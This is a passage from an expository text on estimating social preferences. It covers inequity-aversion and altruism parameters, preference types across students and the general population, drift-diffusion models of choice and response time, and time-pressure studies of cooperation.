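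The third method uses many choices between two allocations and allows for mistakes. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) assumed that people are more likely to choose an option the larger its advantage in utility. They estimated the weights on the other person's payoff together with choice precision, which is how strongly the utility advantage affects the choice. For any weights and precision, the model gives the probability of each choice a person made, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that make the whole series of choices most probable.

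The prices have to vary here too. Suppose a person who is ahead can pay 1 dollar to give someone 3, and does so 7 times out of 10. A rho of 0.46 with a precision of 1 fits these choices as well as a rho of 0.27 with a precision of 10. Only choices at other prices can show whether the person is generous and erratic or close to indifferent at this price.

### The same people in four games

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 calibration compared different groups of people in different games. Blanco and colleagues had the same 72 students, none of them economists, play four two-person games without learning any results between games. They dropped 11 students whose answers gave no single switching point, which left 61.

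The distribution of alpha was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The betas were higher, with 56 percent of people above 0.5 instead of the assumed 40 percent. But the two parameters were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 people (38 percent) had a beta larger than their alpha, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. These results undermine their 1999 assumption that high alphas go with high betas, which they relied on to include enforcers in their population.

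Blanco and colleagues then used each person's alpha and beta to predict four other decisions. In the public-goods game, each pound in the pot paid 0.70 pounds to both players, so contributing required a beta above 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved after the other. They earned 14 pounds each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 17 and the cooperator 7. A second mover should cooperate after the first mover cooperates if 14 is more than 17 − 10 × beta, which again requires a beta above 0.3.

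| Decision | Who should make it | People expected | People who did | Rate among those expected | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Beta above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute something to the public good | Beta above 0.3 | 41 | 44 | 76% | 65% |
| Cooperate after the other has cooperated | Beta above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |
| Cooperate as first mover | Alpha below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |

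The expected and observed numbers are statistically indistinguishable in every row but the third. If the four games had involved four different groups of people, the model would have looked fairly successful. But in those same rows, the people the model had picked out were not significantly more likely than the rest to make the decision (right-hand columns). Thirteen of the 20 people whose beta was too low for the model to predict any contribution did contribute. A person's own parameter helped to predict only the second mover's decision (third row), where the model got the total wrong.

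Beliefs may account for some of these failures. A proposer with a low beta may offer half for fear of rejection, and the threshold of 0.52 for first movers assumes that they know how many second movers have a beta above 0.3. Beta may predict second movers' decisions best because they don't have to guess what the other player will do. Measurement error also matters, because each parameter is estimated from a single switching point. But neither explanation accounts for the 13 contributors, because a person with a beta well below 0.3 should contribute nothing, whatever they expect the other player to do.

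People who cooperated as second movers also made higher ultimatum offers, contributed more and cooperated more often as first movers, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.49. Nine people offered half, cooperated in both positions and contributed at least half of their money, while eleven did none of these things. If the four decisions had been unrelated, these two groups would have included about 8 people in total instead of 20. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some people follow a norm of cooperating and of demanding cooperation from others. Alpha and beta do not capture this norm, because people who insist on fair treatment have a high alpha, which should make them wary of cooperating as first movers, when they could be exploited.

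When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single alpha and beta to everybody's choices, they got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages of the 1999 population (0.85 and 0.315) and clearly different from zero. Parameters fitted to a whole group can therefore look reasonable even when they describe its individual members poorly.

### Sorting people into types

Models can sort people into a few types, each with its own parameters, instead of using one set for everyone or a separate set for each person. Bruhin and colleagues estimated such types from the choices of Zurich students, who made the same 117 choices in two laboratory sessions three months apart. The other person had first treated the decider kindly or unkindly in 78 of these choices and had done nothing beforehand in the other 39. Of the 174 students who attended both sessions, 14 chose too erratically to analyse. The researchers used Charness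 and Rabin's two-person utility function with one adjustment for kind treatment and another for unkind treatment.

Fitting a single set of weights to all 160 students gave a rho of 0.26 and a sigma of 0.08. Someone with these weights always wants the other person to have more, yet at some prices up to a fifth of the students chose to lower the other person's payoff, mostly when they were behind. The pooled model can account for those choices only as mistakes.

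A mixture model assumes instead that the population contains a fixed number of types, each with its own weights and precision. The estimation finds each type's weights and share of the population that make the data most probable, without researchers describing the types or assigning people to them in advance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a person belongs to each type. Suppose two types make up 50 and 40 percent of the population, and a person's choices are 100 times as probable under the second type as under the first. If no other type fits, the probability that the person belongs to the second type is 40/(40 + 0.5), or about 99 percent.

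The researcher still has to choose the number of types. With three, almost every student belonged to one type with near certainty. With two, the model missed the minority who lowered other people's payoffs, and with four it split one of the types into two groups that were not the same three months later. The table gives approximate shares and the weights implied by what each type would pay, in cents, to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar:

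| Type | Share | Pays when ahead | Pays when behind | Rho | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 86 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | 15 | 7 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Behindness-averse | 10% | Nothing | Pays to lower it | About 0 | Negative |

The first two types fit the Charness-Rabin model. The strong altruists' weights correspond to a lambda of about 0.55 and a delta of about 0.65. People of the third type are envious rather than inequity-averse, since they do not help those who have less. Bruhin and colleagues write that they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, but in the paper's utility function that would require a sigma of about −3.5, which is outside the range the experiment could measure. Bruhin and colleagues probably left out a minus sign when converting the weight into a price. If so, sigma is about −0.44 and people of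 this type would pay about 30 cents.

Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type, although simulations showed that their method would have detected one. Other studies of students report that about half are selfish. They cite 47 percent in Andreoni and Miller's data and between 44 and 54 percent in two studies by Iriberri and Rey-Biel. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits classified 49 percent of their subjects as putting their own payoff first, 19 percent as selfish and competitive, 17 percent as averse to differences and 13 percent as concerned with social welfare.

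These results conflict less than they seem to. A moderate altruist with a rho of 0.13 gives nothing in an ordinary dictator game and defects in most prisoner's dilemmas, but will pay 10 cents to give someone a dollar. Many people classified as selfish in other studies may be moderate altruists who never had the chance to help so cheaply. The number of people classified as selfish therefore depends partly on the lowest price of helping in the experiment.

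The absence of an inequity-averse type is harder to interpret, because none of the choices included an equal allocation. Including one can strongly affect what people choose. In an experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, 71 percent of ultimatum proposers offered (10, 10) when the alternative was (3, 17), but when (11, 9) replaced the equal split, only 33 percent chose it over (3, 17). Some of the Zurich subjects classified as altruists might have given up money for an equal allocation if one had been available.

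The types were fairly stable. After three months, 76 percent of the students were still in the same type, compared with about 42 percent expected if students were reassigned at random to types of the same size. The weights of each type also hardly changed. The response to kind treatment was the least stable part of the model. Membership was least stable in the behindness-averse type, where only 57 percent of the members at the second session had belonged to it at the first.

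Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict behaviour in other games. In ten trust games, a trustee with 1,200 points could keep them all, leaving the trustor with nothing, or give the trustor 900 at a cost that ranged from 0 to 900. If noise and gratitude are ignored, a strong altruist should give the 900 points at any cost up to about 600, and a moderate altruist only up to 135. Personality, intelligence, age and similar measures explained 6 percent of the variation in trustees' choices, and adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 35 percent.

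This comparison favors the types, because their predictions also use the cost of being trustworthy, which varied from game to game, whereas a person's age or personality did not. A fairer comparison is between the types and separate estimates for each of the 160 students. The separate estimates alone did no better than the types alone, and using both explained 37 percent. In two games where people could reward or punish someone, the types explained 27 percent and both together explained 30 percent. Much of the difference between people's estimates within a type therefore seems to be noise, at least with this many choices per person.

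The types' predictions failed where people's choices depended most on how the other player had treated them. Behindness-averse trustees were predicted never to return anything, but they often did when the cost was low or moderate. Both kinds of altruist were predicted never to punish, but they punished people who had turned down an equal split to take more for themselves. Bruhin and colleagues think that people's perceptions of kindness and hostility vary between games, and that a model would have to measure these perceptions to predict reciprocity accurately.

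### Students and the general population

All of these type estimates come from students, and students turn out to be unusual. Fehr and Charness compare studies that used Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, a set of menus in which one option is always an equal allocation and the other puts the decider ahead or behind. The switching points show whether a person's weight on the other's payoff is positive or negative in each position. The table gives the lowest and highest shares in five student samples and four broad population samples:

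| Type | Students | Broad population |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequity-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

Inequity aversion was more common in every population sample than in any student sample, and selfishness was less common. Fehr and Charness report that Fisman and colleagues found a similar difference using budget sets, even after controlling for age. This fits earlier evidence that economics students care unusually little about equality, though this gap is between students in general and everyone else.

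Fehr and Charness also conclude that altruism is more common among students, with an average share of 37 percent compared with 19 percent in the population samples. This conclusion is less secure because the 19 percent average gives larger samples more weight, and about three quarters of the people in it come from two waves of the same German panel, where 13 and 12 percent were altruistic. The share was 28 percent in the United States and 47 percent in Denmark, so it differs among these countries about as much as it does between students and the general population.

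The test also classifies people only by the signs of their weights, not their size, so a person who would pay a trivial amount to avoid being behind counts as inequity-averse. Studies that group people by their whole pattern of choices find somewhat different shares. In Denmark, that method classified 37 percent as inequity-averse, 30 percent as altruistic and 33 percent as mainly selfish, while the Equality Equivalence Test gave 23, 47 and 20 percent. In two Swiss samples, the inequity-averse made up 51 and 46 percent.

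In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found the same three groups independently in four data sets, using a method that does not fix the number of types in advance. The groups were stable over time. A model with these groups predicted new choices as well as one with separate parameters for each person, and better than one that treated everyone as the same average person. The case for a small number of types is therefore strong, though their shares depend on the country and the method.

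The largest collection of estimates, Nunnari and Pozzi's (2022) *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, covers both students and other people. It includes 289 estimates of alpha and beta from 40 articles. With more weight given to the more precise estimates, the average alpha is 0.47 (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.64) and the average beta is 0.33 (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.40). In an updated version cited by Fehr and Charness (2024), the average alpha is 0.53 and the average beta is still 0.33.

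Estimates of alpha vary widely around the average. The median was only 0.12, and 57 of 145 estimates were zero or negative. A responder with an alpha of 0.47 rejects offers below 24 percent, while one with an alpha of 0.12 accepts anything above 10 percent. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible bias in which results journals publish, alpha fell to 0.34 and beta rose to 0.40, though they found no compelling evidence of such a bias.

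The typical estimate is consistent with inequity aversion but not with Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that alpha is at least as large as beta. Alpha exceeded beta in only about 40 percent of the studies' paired estimates, and the two parameters were uncorrelated. Blanco and colleagues had also found no correlation among individuals.

### Using a parameter in another game

The Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models assign opposite signs to sigma, and both signs occur, often in the same experiment. Each model describes some people well, so a result that favors one model mostly reflects which type was more common among the participants. The Charness-Rabin weights are the better starting point for students making unprovoked choices, but in the general population of several countries, a negative sigma combined with a positive rho is at least as common. The inequity-averse people in these samples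 may fit either the Fehr-Schmidt or the Bolton-Ockenfels model.

Allowing people to differ also makes a model harder to refute, since almost any single choice fits somebody's parameters. The model therefore has to be tested by measuring parameters in one set of choices and using them to predict another set. The evidence from such tests supports using a parameter in a new game only if that game puts people in a similar position to the game in which the parameter was measured.

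Alpha is the clearest example. In Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game, 69 percent of people had an alpha above 0.4, so they would have rejected an offer of (16, 4). Yet none of Charness and Rabin's dictators chose (0, 0) over (800, 200), which is the same 4-to-1 split. In the Zurich study, only about 10 percent of students put a negative weight on the payoff of someone richer. These were different people in different countries, but envy is unlikely to vary so much between groups of students. An alpha from an ultimatum game probably includes some retaliation. It may be useful for predicting rejections in another bargaining game, but a researcher who used it to predict how people vote on a tax, or whether they will help a richer colleague, would expect far too much hostility.

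Beta estimated in one game predicts choices in another better when, in both, the decider is ahead, moves last and faces a similar price for reducing inequality. Blanco and colleagues' menu and the second move in their prisoner's dilemma both meet these conditions, and beta helped to predict individual choices there. Proposers and first movers are in a different position because their decisions also depend on what they expect others to do. Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of beta, unlike those of alpha, are lower in strategic games than in individual decisions. Fehr and Charness give averages of 0.21 for strategic games and 0.39 for individual decisions. The threshold for second movers to cooperate in Blanco and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is 0.3, so if everyone had the average beta, they would all defect at 0.21 and all cooperate at 0.39.

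The link is weaker outside the laboratory. A meta-analysis, *Do risk time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior* (2026), found that prosocial preferences measured in experiments predict environmental behaviour, but that laboratory measures of preferences are modestly related to sustainable behaviour overall. Prosocial preferences predicted this behaviour better when researchers measured them in the field or described the choices in terms of their real effects.

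## Turning utility into choices and response times

A utility function predicts that a person who faces the same choice twice will choose the same option both times. Real people often don't, so a researcher who estimates alpha, beta, rho or sigma from a series of choices has to make some assumption about noise. A common one is the logit rule, which Charness and Rabin used for their pooled estimates. If two options have utilities U1 and U2, the probability of choosing the first is

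P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gamma × (U1 − U2))).

Gamma is choice precision. If gamma is zero, every choice is a coin toss. Each extra unit of utility an option offers multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(gamma). Charness and Rabin estimate a gamma of 0.014 for the model with rho and sigma, so an advantage of 50 units doubles the odds and an advantage of 100 quadruples them.

In the choice between (750, 375) and (400, 400), a Fehr-Schmidt decider with an alpha of 0.5 values (750, 375) at 375 − 0.5 × 375 = 187.5, which is 212.5 less than the alternative. At a gamma of 0.014, this decider chooses (750, 375) about 5 percent of the time. A Charness-Rabin decider with a sigma of 0.1 values it at 412.5, which is 12.5 more than the alternative, and at the same gamma chooses it about 54 percent of the time.

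With noise, a single choice can no longer refute a model, but choice frequencies still can. Among 80 people with an alpha of 0.5, about 4 would choose (750, 375) by mistake, but 39 of Charness and Rabin's 80 dictators chose it. Self-interest is harder to rule out, because a selfish person loses only 25 by choosing (750, 375) and at this precision would do so 41 percent of the time. Choices are more informative when a mistake loses more money. Between (800, 200) and (0, 0), the same Fehr-Schmidt decider would choose (0, 0) 80 percent of the time, a selfish person 6 percent and the Charness-Rabin decider 3 percent. None of the 36 people who faced this choice chose (0, 0).

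The estimate of gamma also depends on what the utility function leaves out. When Charness and Rabin assumed pure self-interest, their estimate was only 0.004, because the model had to treat every sacrifice as noise. Differences between people also lower the estimate if the model gives everyone the same weights.

### Evidence that builds up over time

The drift-diffusion model predicts how long a choice takes, which the logit rule does not. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) show in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that the model's simplest version implies the logit rule.

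In this model, the decider gathers noisy evidence about which option is better. The evidence starts at zero, so there is no initial bias towards either option. In each short interval it moves by the drift, d, times the length of the interval, plus a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance equal to that length. The drift is proportional to the difference in utility:

d = k × (U1 − U2).

The decider chooses the first option if the evidence reaches an upper barrier at h before it reaches a lower barrier at −h, and the second option otherwise.

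To find the probability of each choice, compare a path that ends at the upper barrier with its mirror image, which ends at the lower barrier at the same moment. Without drift the two paths are equally likely. With drift, the upper path is exp(2hd) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes. The odds of choosing the first option are therefore exp(2hd), which gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hd)).

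The mean decision time follows from this probability. The evidence ends at h with probability P and at −h otherwise, so on average it ends at h × (2P − 1), which equals h × tanh(hd). The noise averages out to zero, so this must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. Hence

mean decision time = (h/d) × tanh(hd).

As the drift approaches zero, the mean time approaches its maximum of h².

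Replacing d with k × (U1 − U2) in the formula for P gives the logit rule with gamma = 2hk. Precision therefore rises with k, because utility differences drive the evidence more strongly, and with h, because the decider waits for more evidence.

Any of the three utility functions can set the drift. With h = 1 and k = 0.007, gamma is 0.014, and the predictions for (750, 375) against (400, 400) are:

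| Decider | Utility advantage of (750, 375) | Chance of choosing it | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt, alpha = 0.5 | −212.5 | 5% | 0.61 |
| ERC (quadratic), b/a = 10,000 | −164 | 9% | 0.71 |
| Selfish | −25 | 41% | 0.99 |
| Charness-Rabin, sigma = 0.1 | 12.5 | 54% | 1.00 |
| Charness-Rabin, sigma = 0.2 | 50 | 67% | 0.96 |

The response times are in arbitrary units, but their ratios are meaningful. The Charness-Rabin decider with a sigma of 0.1 is almost indifferent and takes about 64 percent longer than the Fehr-Schmidt decider.

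The mirror-image argument also implies, as Echenique and colleagues point out, that response times for a given pair of options have the same distribution whichever option the person chooses. If someone's generous choices are slower than their selfish ones, the basic model can explain this only by differences between the pairs of options that led to each.

### What response times add

Choices alone identify only the product of h and k. If the decider doubles h and k falls by half, every probability in the table stays the same, but every decision takes four times as long. Echenique and colleagues separate h from k by scoring the first option as 1 and the second as −1, then dividing the average choice by the average decision time, which gives d/h. If someone chooses the first option 80 percent of the time and takes 1.5 seconds on average, d/h is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The odds of 4 to 1 imply that hd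 is 0.69, so the drift d is about 0.53 and the barrier h is about 1.32.

Response times are most useful when a person nearly always chooses the same way. Suppose someone who is ahead can pay a dollar to give the other person either 1 or 4 dollars. A selfish person considers only the dollar they would lose, so they take equally long over both choices. Someone with a rho of 0.13 loses 0.74 in utility by helping in the first case and 0.35 in the second. If h is 1 and k is 3 per dollar, this person helps about 1 percent of the time in the first case and 11 percent in the second, but takes about 70 percent longer over the second. In five such choices the person would probably refuse every time, as a selfish person would, but the slower refusals would show some concern for the other.

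Response times can also show whether an even split in a group's choices comes from indifference or from strong opposing preferences, because indifferent people decide slowly and people with strong preferences decide quickly.

An experimenter who records response times still has to vary the price of helping, because a large utility difference with a low k can produce the same drift as a small difference with a high k.

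Altruistic choices fit the central prediction that people slow down near indifference. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), response times were longest at the exchange rates where the fitted model predicted indifference. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (2024) describes a way to estimate a dictator's preferred division without knowing the dictator's choices. In its model, utility falls with the squared distance from that division, so a dictator who would ideally keep 70 points out of 100 should be slowest when choosing between keeping 60 and keeping 80. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. After being fitted to 100 choices per person, the method mispredicted 6 percent of the next 40, and it predicted better with response times than without them.

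### Choosing between oneself and a stranger

The best-known application to social preferences is *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, by Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015). They scanned the brains of 51 men from the Caltech community, who each made 180 choices affecting an anonymous partner in another room. Each choice was between $50 for each person and a proposal that gave one more than $50 and the other less. Subjects had four seconds to answer on a scale from "Strong No" to "Strong Yes". A computer then carried out the choice with 60 percent probability and otherwise reversed it. One randomly selected trial counted for money.

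Subjects chose generously, giving up money to help the partner, in 21 percent of trials (range 0 to 61 percent). On average they sacrificed $3.73 per trial and gave the partner $8.31.

In the model, the drift towards accepting a proposal is

w_self × (self − 50) + w_other × (other − 50).

This is the simple utility function with a fixed weight on the other person's money, so equality has no special value in it. Hutcherson and colleagues added a delay for reading the screen and pressing a button, which averaged 0.87 seconds. They also let the barriers move closer together over time, so that people need less evidence the longer a decision takes. The average weights were 0.006 on own money and 0.001 on the partner's, so the average subject would give up a dollar only if the partner gained about six.

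Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's trials and used it to predict the other half. Across people, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.94 for giving and 0.96 for response times. Within each person, across the nine types of proposal, it averaged 0.88 for acceptance rates but only 0.53 for response times.

Generous choices took 2.30 seconds on average and selfish ones 2.13. The model predicted nearly the same difference (2.27 and 2.07 seconds) without assuming that people have to restrain a selfish impulse before they can give. With the average weights, accepting (100, 40) has a value of −0.01, so the decider is nearly indifferent and sometimes accepts after long deliberation. Accepting (20, 80) has a value of 0.15, so the decider quickly takes the money. Most generous choices come from proposals of the first kind, so they are slower on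 average. As the model predicted, the difference in response times was smaller in more generous people.

The same reasoning applies to differences between people. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that more prosocial participants put more effort into their decisions. This would be expected if caring about others brings the two options closer in value. The pattern should reverse among people who care so much that helping is clearly the better option.

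The brain scans broadly fitted the model. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, rose with the subject's own payoff. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people, rose with the partner's payoff. There was only weak evidence, however, that it responded more to the partner's payoff than to the subject's own. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to both payoffs and to how much the subject liked the proposal, which is consistent with it combining the payoffs into a single value.

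Two of these regions, the prefrontal one and the temporoparietal junction, were more active during generous choices. Other researchers had interpreted similar findings as signs that giving is rewarding or requires self-control. In Hutcherson and colleagues' data, the difference in activity disappeared once they accounted for the amount of evidence accumulation the model predicted. This removes one reason for assuming that reward or self-control is involved, but it does not rule out either.

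They treated the fitted weights as each person's true preferences and estimated that 49 percent of generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10 percent of selfish ones. These figures are averages across people, so someone who made three generous choices counts as much as someone who made a hundred. Generous choices were also much rarer than selfish ones, so if the same rates applied to all the choices pooled together, about 10 percent of them would be mistakenly generous and 8 percent mistakenly selfish, a much smaller gap.

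The 49 percent estimate also depends on the particular utility function used, though some of the errors are probably real. Someone with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 prefers (50, 50) to both (20, 80) and (100, 40). No fixed weight on the partner's money produces both choices, because refusing (20, 80) requires a weight above 1 and refusing (100, 40) requires a weight below 0.2. A model with a low fixed weight would therefore count the generous refusal of (20, 80) as a mistake, even though it is what this person wants. Hutcherson and colleagues also fitted a version that allowed different parameters when the subject was ahead and when the subject was behind. It described choices better, with a lower weight on the partner's payoff when the subject was behind, and they report that their other results did not change qualitatively.

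Hutcherson and colleagues used the reversals to look for independent evidence that generous choices were sometimes mistakes. If a generous choice was a mistake, the subject should be relieved when the computer overturns it. After controlling for the amounts received, activity in the prefrontal region responded more favourably to reversals of generous choices than to reversals of selfish ones. The effect was larger in people whose generous choices the model more often classified as errors (a correlation of 0.43). But a person may sincerely choose to give and still be relieved to keep the money when the computer overturns that choice.

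### Inequity and efficiency in the drift

Later models added a term for fairness. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018) and *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (2025) both use a drift of the form

w_self × self + w_other × other − w_fair × |self − other|.

The 2025 study estimates these weights separately for recipients who differ in need and merit. It is tempting to read a positive w_fair as inequity aversion, but the algebra does not support this. Collecting the terms for someone who is ahead and for someone who is behind, and scaling the weights to add up to 1, gives

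rho = (w_other + w_fair) / (w_self + w_other);

sigma = (w_other − w_fair) / (w_self + w_other).

The three-term drift is therefore another form of Charness and Rabin's two-person formula. The fairness weight, w_fair, is positive whenever rho is larger than sigma, which is true of most people in both the Charness-Rabin and Fehr-Schmidt models. A Charness-Rabin decision-maker with rho = 0.4 and sigma = 0.2 has w_fair = 0.1 and w_other = 0.3. A Fehr-Schmidt decision-maker with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25 has w_fair = 0.375 and w_other = −0.125. The two models differ in whether w_fair is larger than w_other.

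Efficiency terms raise a similar problem, because the total is the sum of the two payoffs, so giving it a separate weight in a linear model is the same as changing the weights on self and other. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, compared three models of choices by 44 people, using the logit rule without response times. The version with only Charness and Rabin's weights and a single precision clearly beat a version with an added concern for efficiency, but given this equivalence, the result does not show that people ignored efficiency. Participants' average weight on the other person's payoff was 0.18 when they were ahead and 0.10 when they were behind. Because the weight was positive even when they were behind, the average participant was closer to the Charness-Rabin model than to inequity aversion.

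The same study shows why it helps to estimate weights and precision separately. Weak electrical stimulation meant to synchronise frontal and parietal brain areas raised the share of altruistic choices from about 14 or 15 percent to 16 percent. More noise could have had the same effect in people who mostly choose selfishly. But a model that let precision vary with the stimulation did worse than one in which only the weights could change, so Hu, Moisa and Ruff concluded that people had put more weight on the other person's payoff. *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism* (Hu, Konovalov and Ruff, 2023), an earlier study without stimulation, used the Charness-Rabin utility difference to drive an accumulator in which old evidence gradually fades. Electrical activity over the parietal cortex followed the accumulation both when people were ahead and when they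 were behind.

Studies that start from the Fehr-Schmidt model find support for its two parameters. In *Causal roles of prefrontal and temporo-parietal theta oscillations for inequity aversion* (2023), a version with both alpha and beta explained dictators' choices much better than a version with one parameter for all inequality. The Fehr-Schmidt model leaves out concern for efficiency, a limitation noted in the paper, so this comparison cannot show whether inequity aversion was the right starting point.

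Numano, Frith and Haruno (2026), in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, tested inequity terms in a full drift-diffusion model. Their 63 participants responded to ultimatum offers within ten seconds, and rejected 74 percent of offers of a tenth of the money and 18 percent of offers of two fifths. The best model's drift rate included the responder's own payoff and separate terms for being behind and being ahead. A drift rate based only on the two players' payoffs could not account for the choices and response times.

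The evidence for the term for being behind is much stronger than for the term for being ahead. Only the term for being behind predicted rejections in a separate regression, and responders were ahead in only 14 trials per person. Like any alpha estimated from an ultimatum game, the term for being behind probably includes some retaliation. When the offer was 10 or 20 percent, responders took longer to accept than to reject. Numano and colleagues think that people who accept such offers have to regulate their feelings about unfairness. But a slow acceptance, like slow generosity, may also come from someone who is nearly indifferent.

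Adding the terms of the drift may be too simple. In *Adult age differences in the integration of values for self and other* (2025), the best of 12 models included the product of the two payoffs, so the value of an extra euro for one person depended on how much the other received. In the linear Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models, that value changes only when the decider moves from being ahead to being behind.

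### Different mechanisms, similar behaviour

People may also take in the two payoffs at different times. In *Relative social status alters the synchrony of attribute integration in altruistic decisions* (2025), people of lower relative status started processing the other person's payoff earlier, while the weights on the two payoffs stayed the same. Suppose a decision takes one second and the other person's payoff begins to count only after 0.3 seconds. That payoff then influences the evidence for 70 percent of the time. A model that assumes both payoffs count from the start would underestimate its weight by roughly 30 percent, so a difference in timing may look like a weaker social preference.

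Race models replace the single balance of evidence with a separate accumulator for each option, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. Echenique and colleagues found that the drift-diffusion model predicted choices between earlier and later payments better than one such race model did, but the result may not carry over to social choices. If the drift-diffusion model's barriers close in over time, late decisions rest on less evidence, so mistakes take longer on average than correct choices between the same options. A researcher who assumed fixed barriers might take these slow mistakes as a sign of some other process.

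Comparisons between models with and without response times are also easy to misread. Numano and colleagues report a score of 1,750 for a logit model of their data and 7,450 for their drift-diffusion model, where lower is better, and conclude that the logit model explains choices better. But they also give 7,450 as the score for fitting choices and response times together, which is harder, so the two scores do not seem comparable.

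In all of these methods, the researcher chooses the form of the utility function by writing a formula for the drift, and estimates only its weights from the data. None of the drift formulas in these studies includes ERC's relative share, so their good fits are not evidence against ERC. A researcher could instead estimate a separate drift for every pair of options and then check which utility function reproduces those drifts. But people would have to face each pair many times, and they might start repeating their earlier answers instead of weighing the payoffs again.

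## Time pressure, intuition and deliberation

In the drift-diffusion model, people weigh both payoffs in a single process until they have enough evidence to choose. Dual-process theories instead assume that a fast, automatic process suggests a response, which slower, more effortful thinking may then overrule. If these theories are right, baseline prosociality depends partly on whether people stop to think.

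Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect. In ten studies, they found that people who decided faster cooperated more, and that people who had to decide quickly contributed more to a public good than people who had to wait. Rand and others later explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life people meet the same partners again, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes a habit, which they bring into the laboratory. When they reflect, they notice that a one-shot game won't be repeated, and some of them stop cooperating. People who have not benefited from cooperation may have selfish habits instead, but the hypothesis predicts that reflection never makes anyone more generous.

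Capraro (2019) formalizes the idea in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* by assuming that people relying on intuition play an equilibrium of the everyday game that resembles the one in front of them, while people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the actual game. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 35 dollars instead of 30. If the game is repeated and both players defect from then on, the defector earns 20 dollars instead of 30 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round, but the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is for both players to defect.

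On the opposite view, people are selfish by impulse and need self-control to share. Deliberation should then make them more generous.

### Adding a second process to a utility function

Either view can be combined with a social-preference model in two ways. In the first, people sometimes follow a default response and otherwise choose by utility. If q is the probability of following the default, then

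P(helping) = q × default + (1 − q) × P(helping when choosing by utility),

where the default is 1 for a cooperative habit and 0 for a selfish one. Time pressure raises q.

In a choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375), with a choice precision of 0.014, a selfish person who chooses by utility picks (750, 375) 41 percent of the time. If that person instead follows a cooperative default with probability q, the rate rises to 53 percent when q is 0.2 and 82 percent when q is 0.7. This is the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people help from habit and have no social preference. On the opposite view, the default is selfish and the utility function is social. A person with a sigma of 0.1 would pick (750, 375) 54 percent of the time by utility, but the selfish default lowers the rate to 43 percent when q is 0.2 and 16 percent when q is 0.7.

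The second possibility is that deliberation changes the weights in the utility function. If time pressure raised sigma from 0.1 to 0.2, the same person would choose (750, 375) 67 percent of the time instead of 54 percent. People in a hurry who follow a default ignore the payoffs, so they should respond less to the price of helping, whereas people whose weights have changed still compare costs and benefits.

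Time pressure may also make choices noisier. Halving the precision of the selfish person's choices raises the share that are generous from 41 to 46 percent, with no change in preferences. To rule out noise as the explanation, an experimenter needs to include some choices in which most people help. More noise would reduce helping in those choices, while a higher weight on the other person's payoff would increase it.

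### Fast choices and easy choices

The finding that fast deciders cooperate more is weak evidence that cooperation is intuitive, because people also decide fast when a choice is easy. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, pointed out that an experimenter can therefore make either response look intuitive by changing the payoffs. Most people quickly choose to contribute when contributing is cheap and does a lot of good, but the quick responses are selfish when it is expensive and does little good.

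They tested this with 175 Zurich students, who each played three public-goods games in groups of four. The games differed only in m, the return on the pot. Rand, Greene and Nowak had used the middle value.

| Return (m) | Average contribution | Faster half of students | Slower half of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half contributed more than the slower half when the return was high, but less when it was low. The difference at m = 0.5 may be due to chance. If people had an intuition to cooperate regardless of the payoffs, the faster half should have contributed more in all three games. The average contribution was slightly above 50% in the 2012 data, where faster people contributed more, and slightly below 50% in Zurich.

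The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts such a reversal. For someone who expects the others to contribute everything, each unit contributed is worth m + beta − 1. With a beta of 0.6, the values in the three games are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so this person should contribute quickly only in the last game. For a selfish person, the values are −0.7, −0.5 and −0.1, so refusing should be quickest in the first game.

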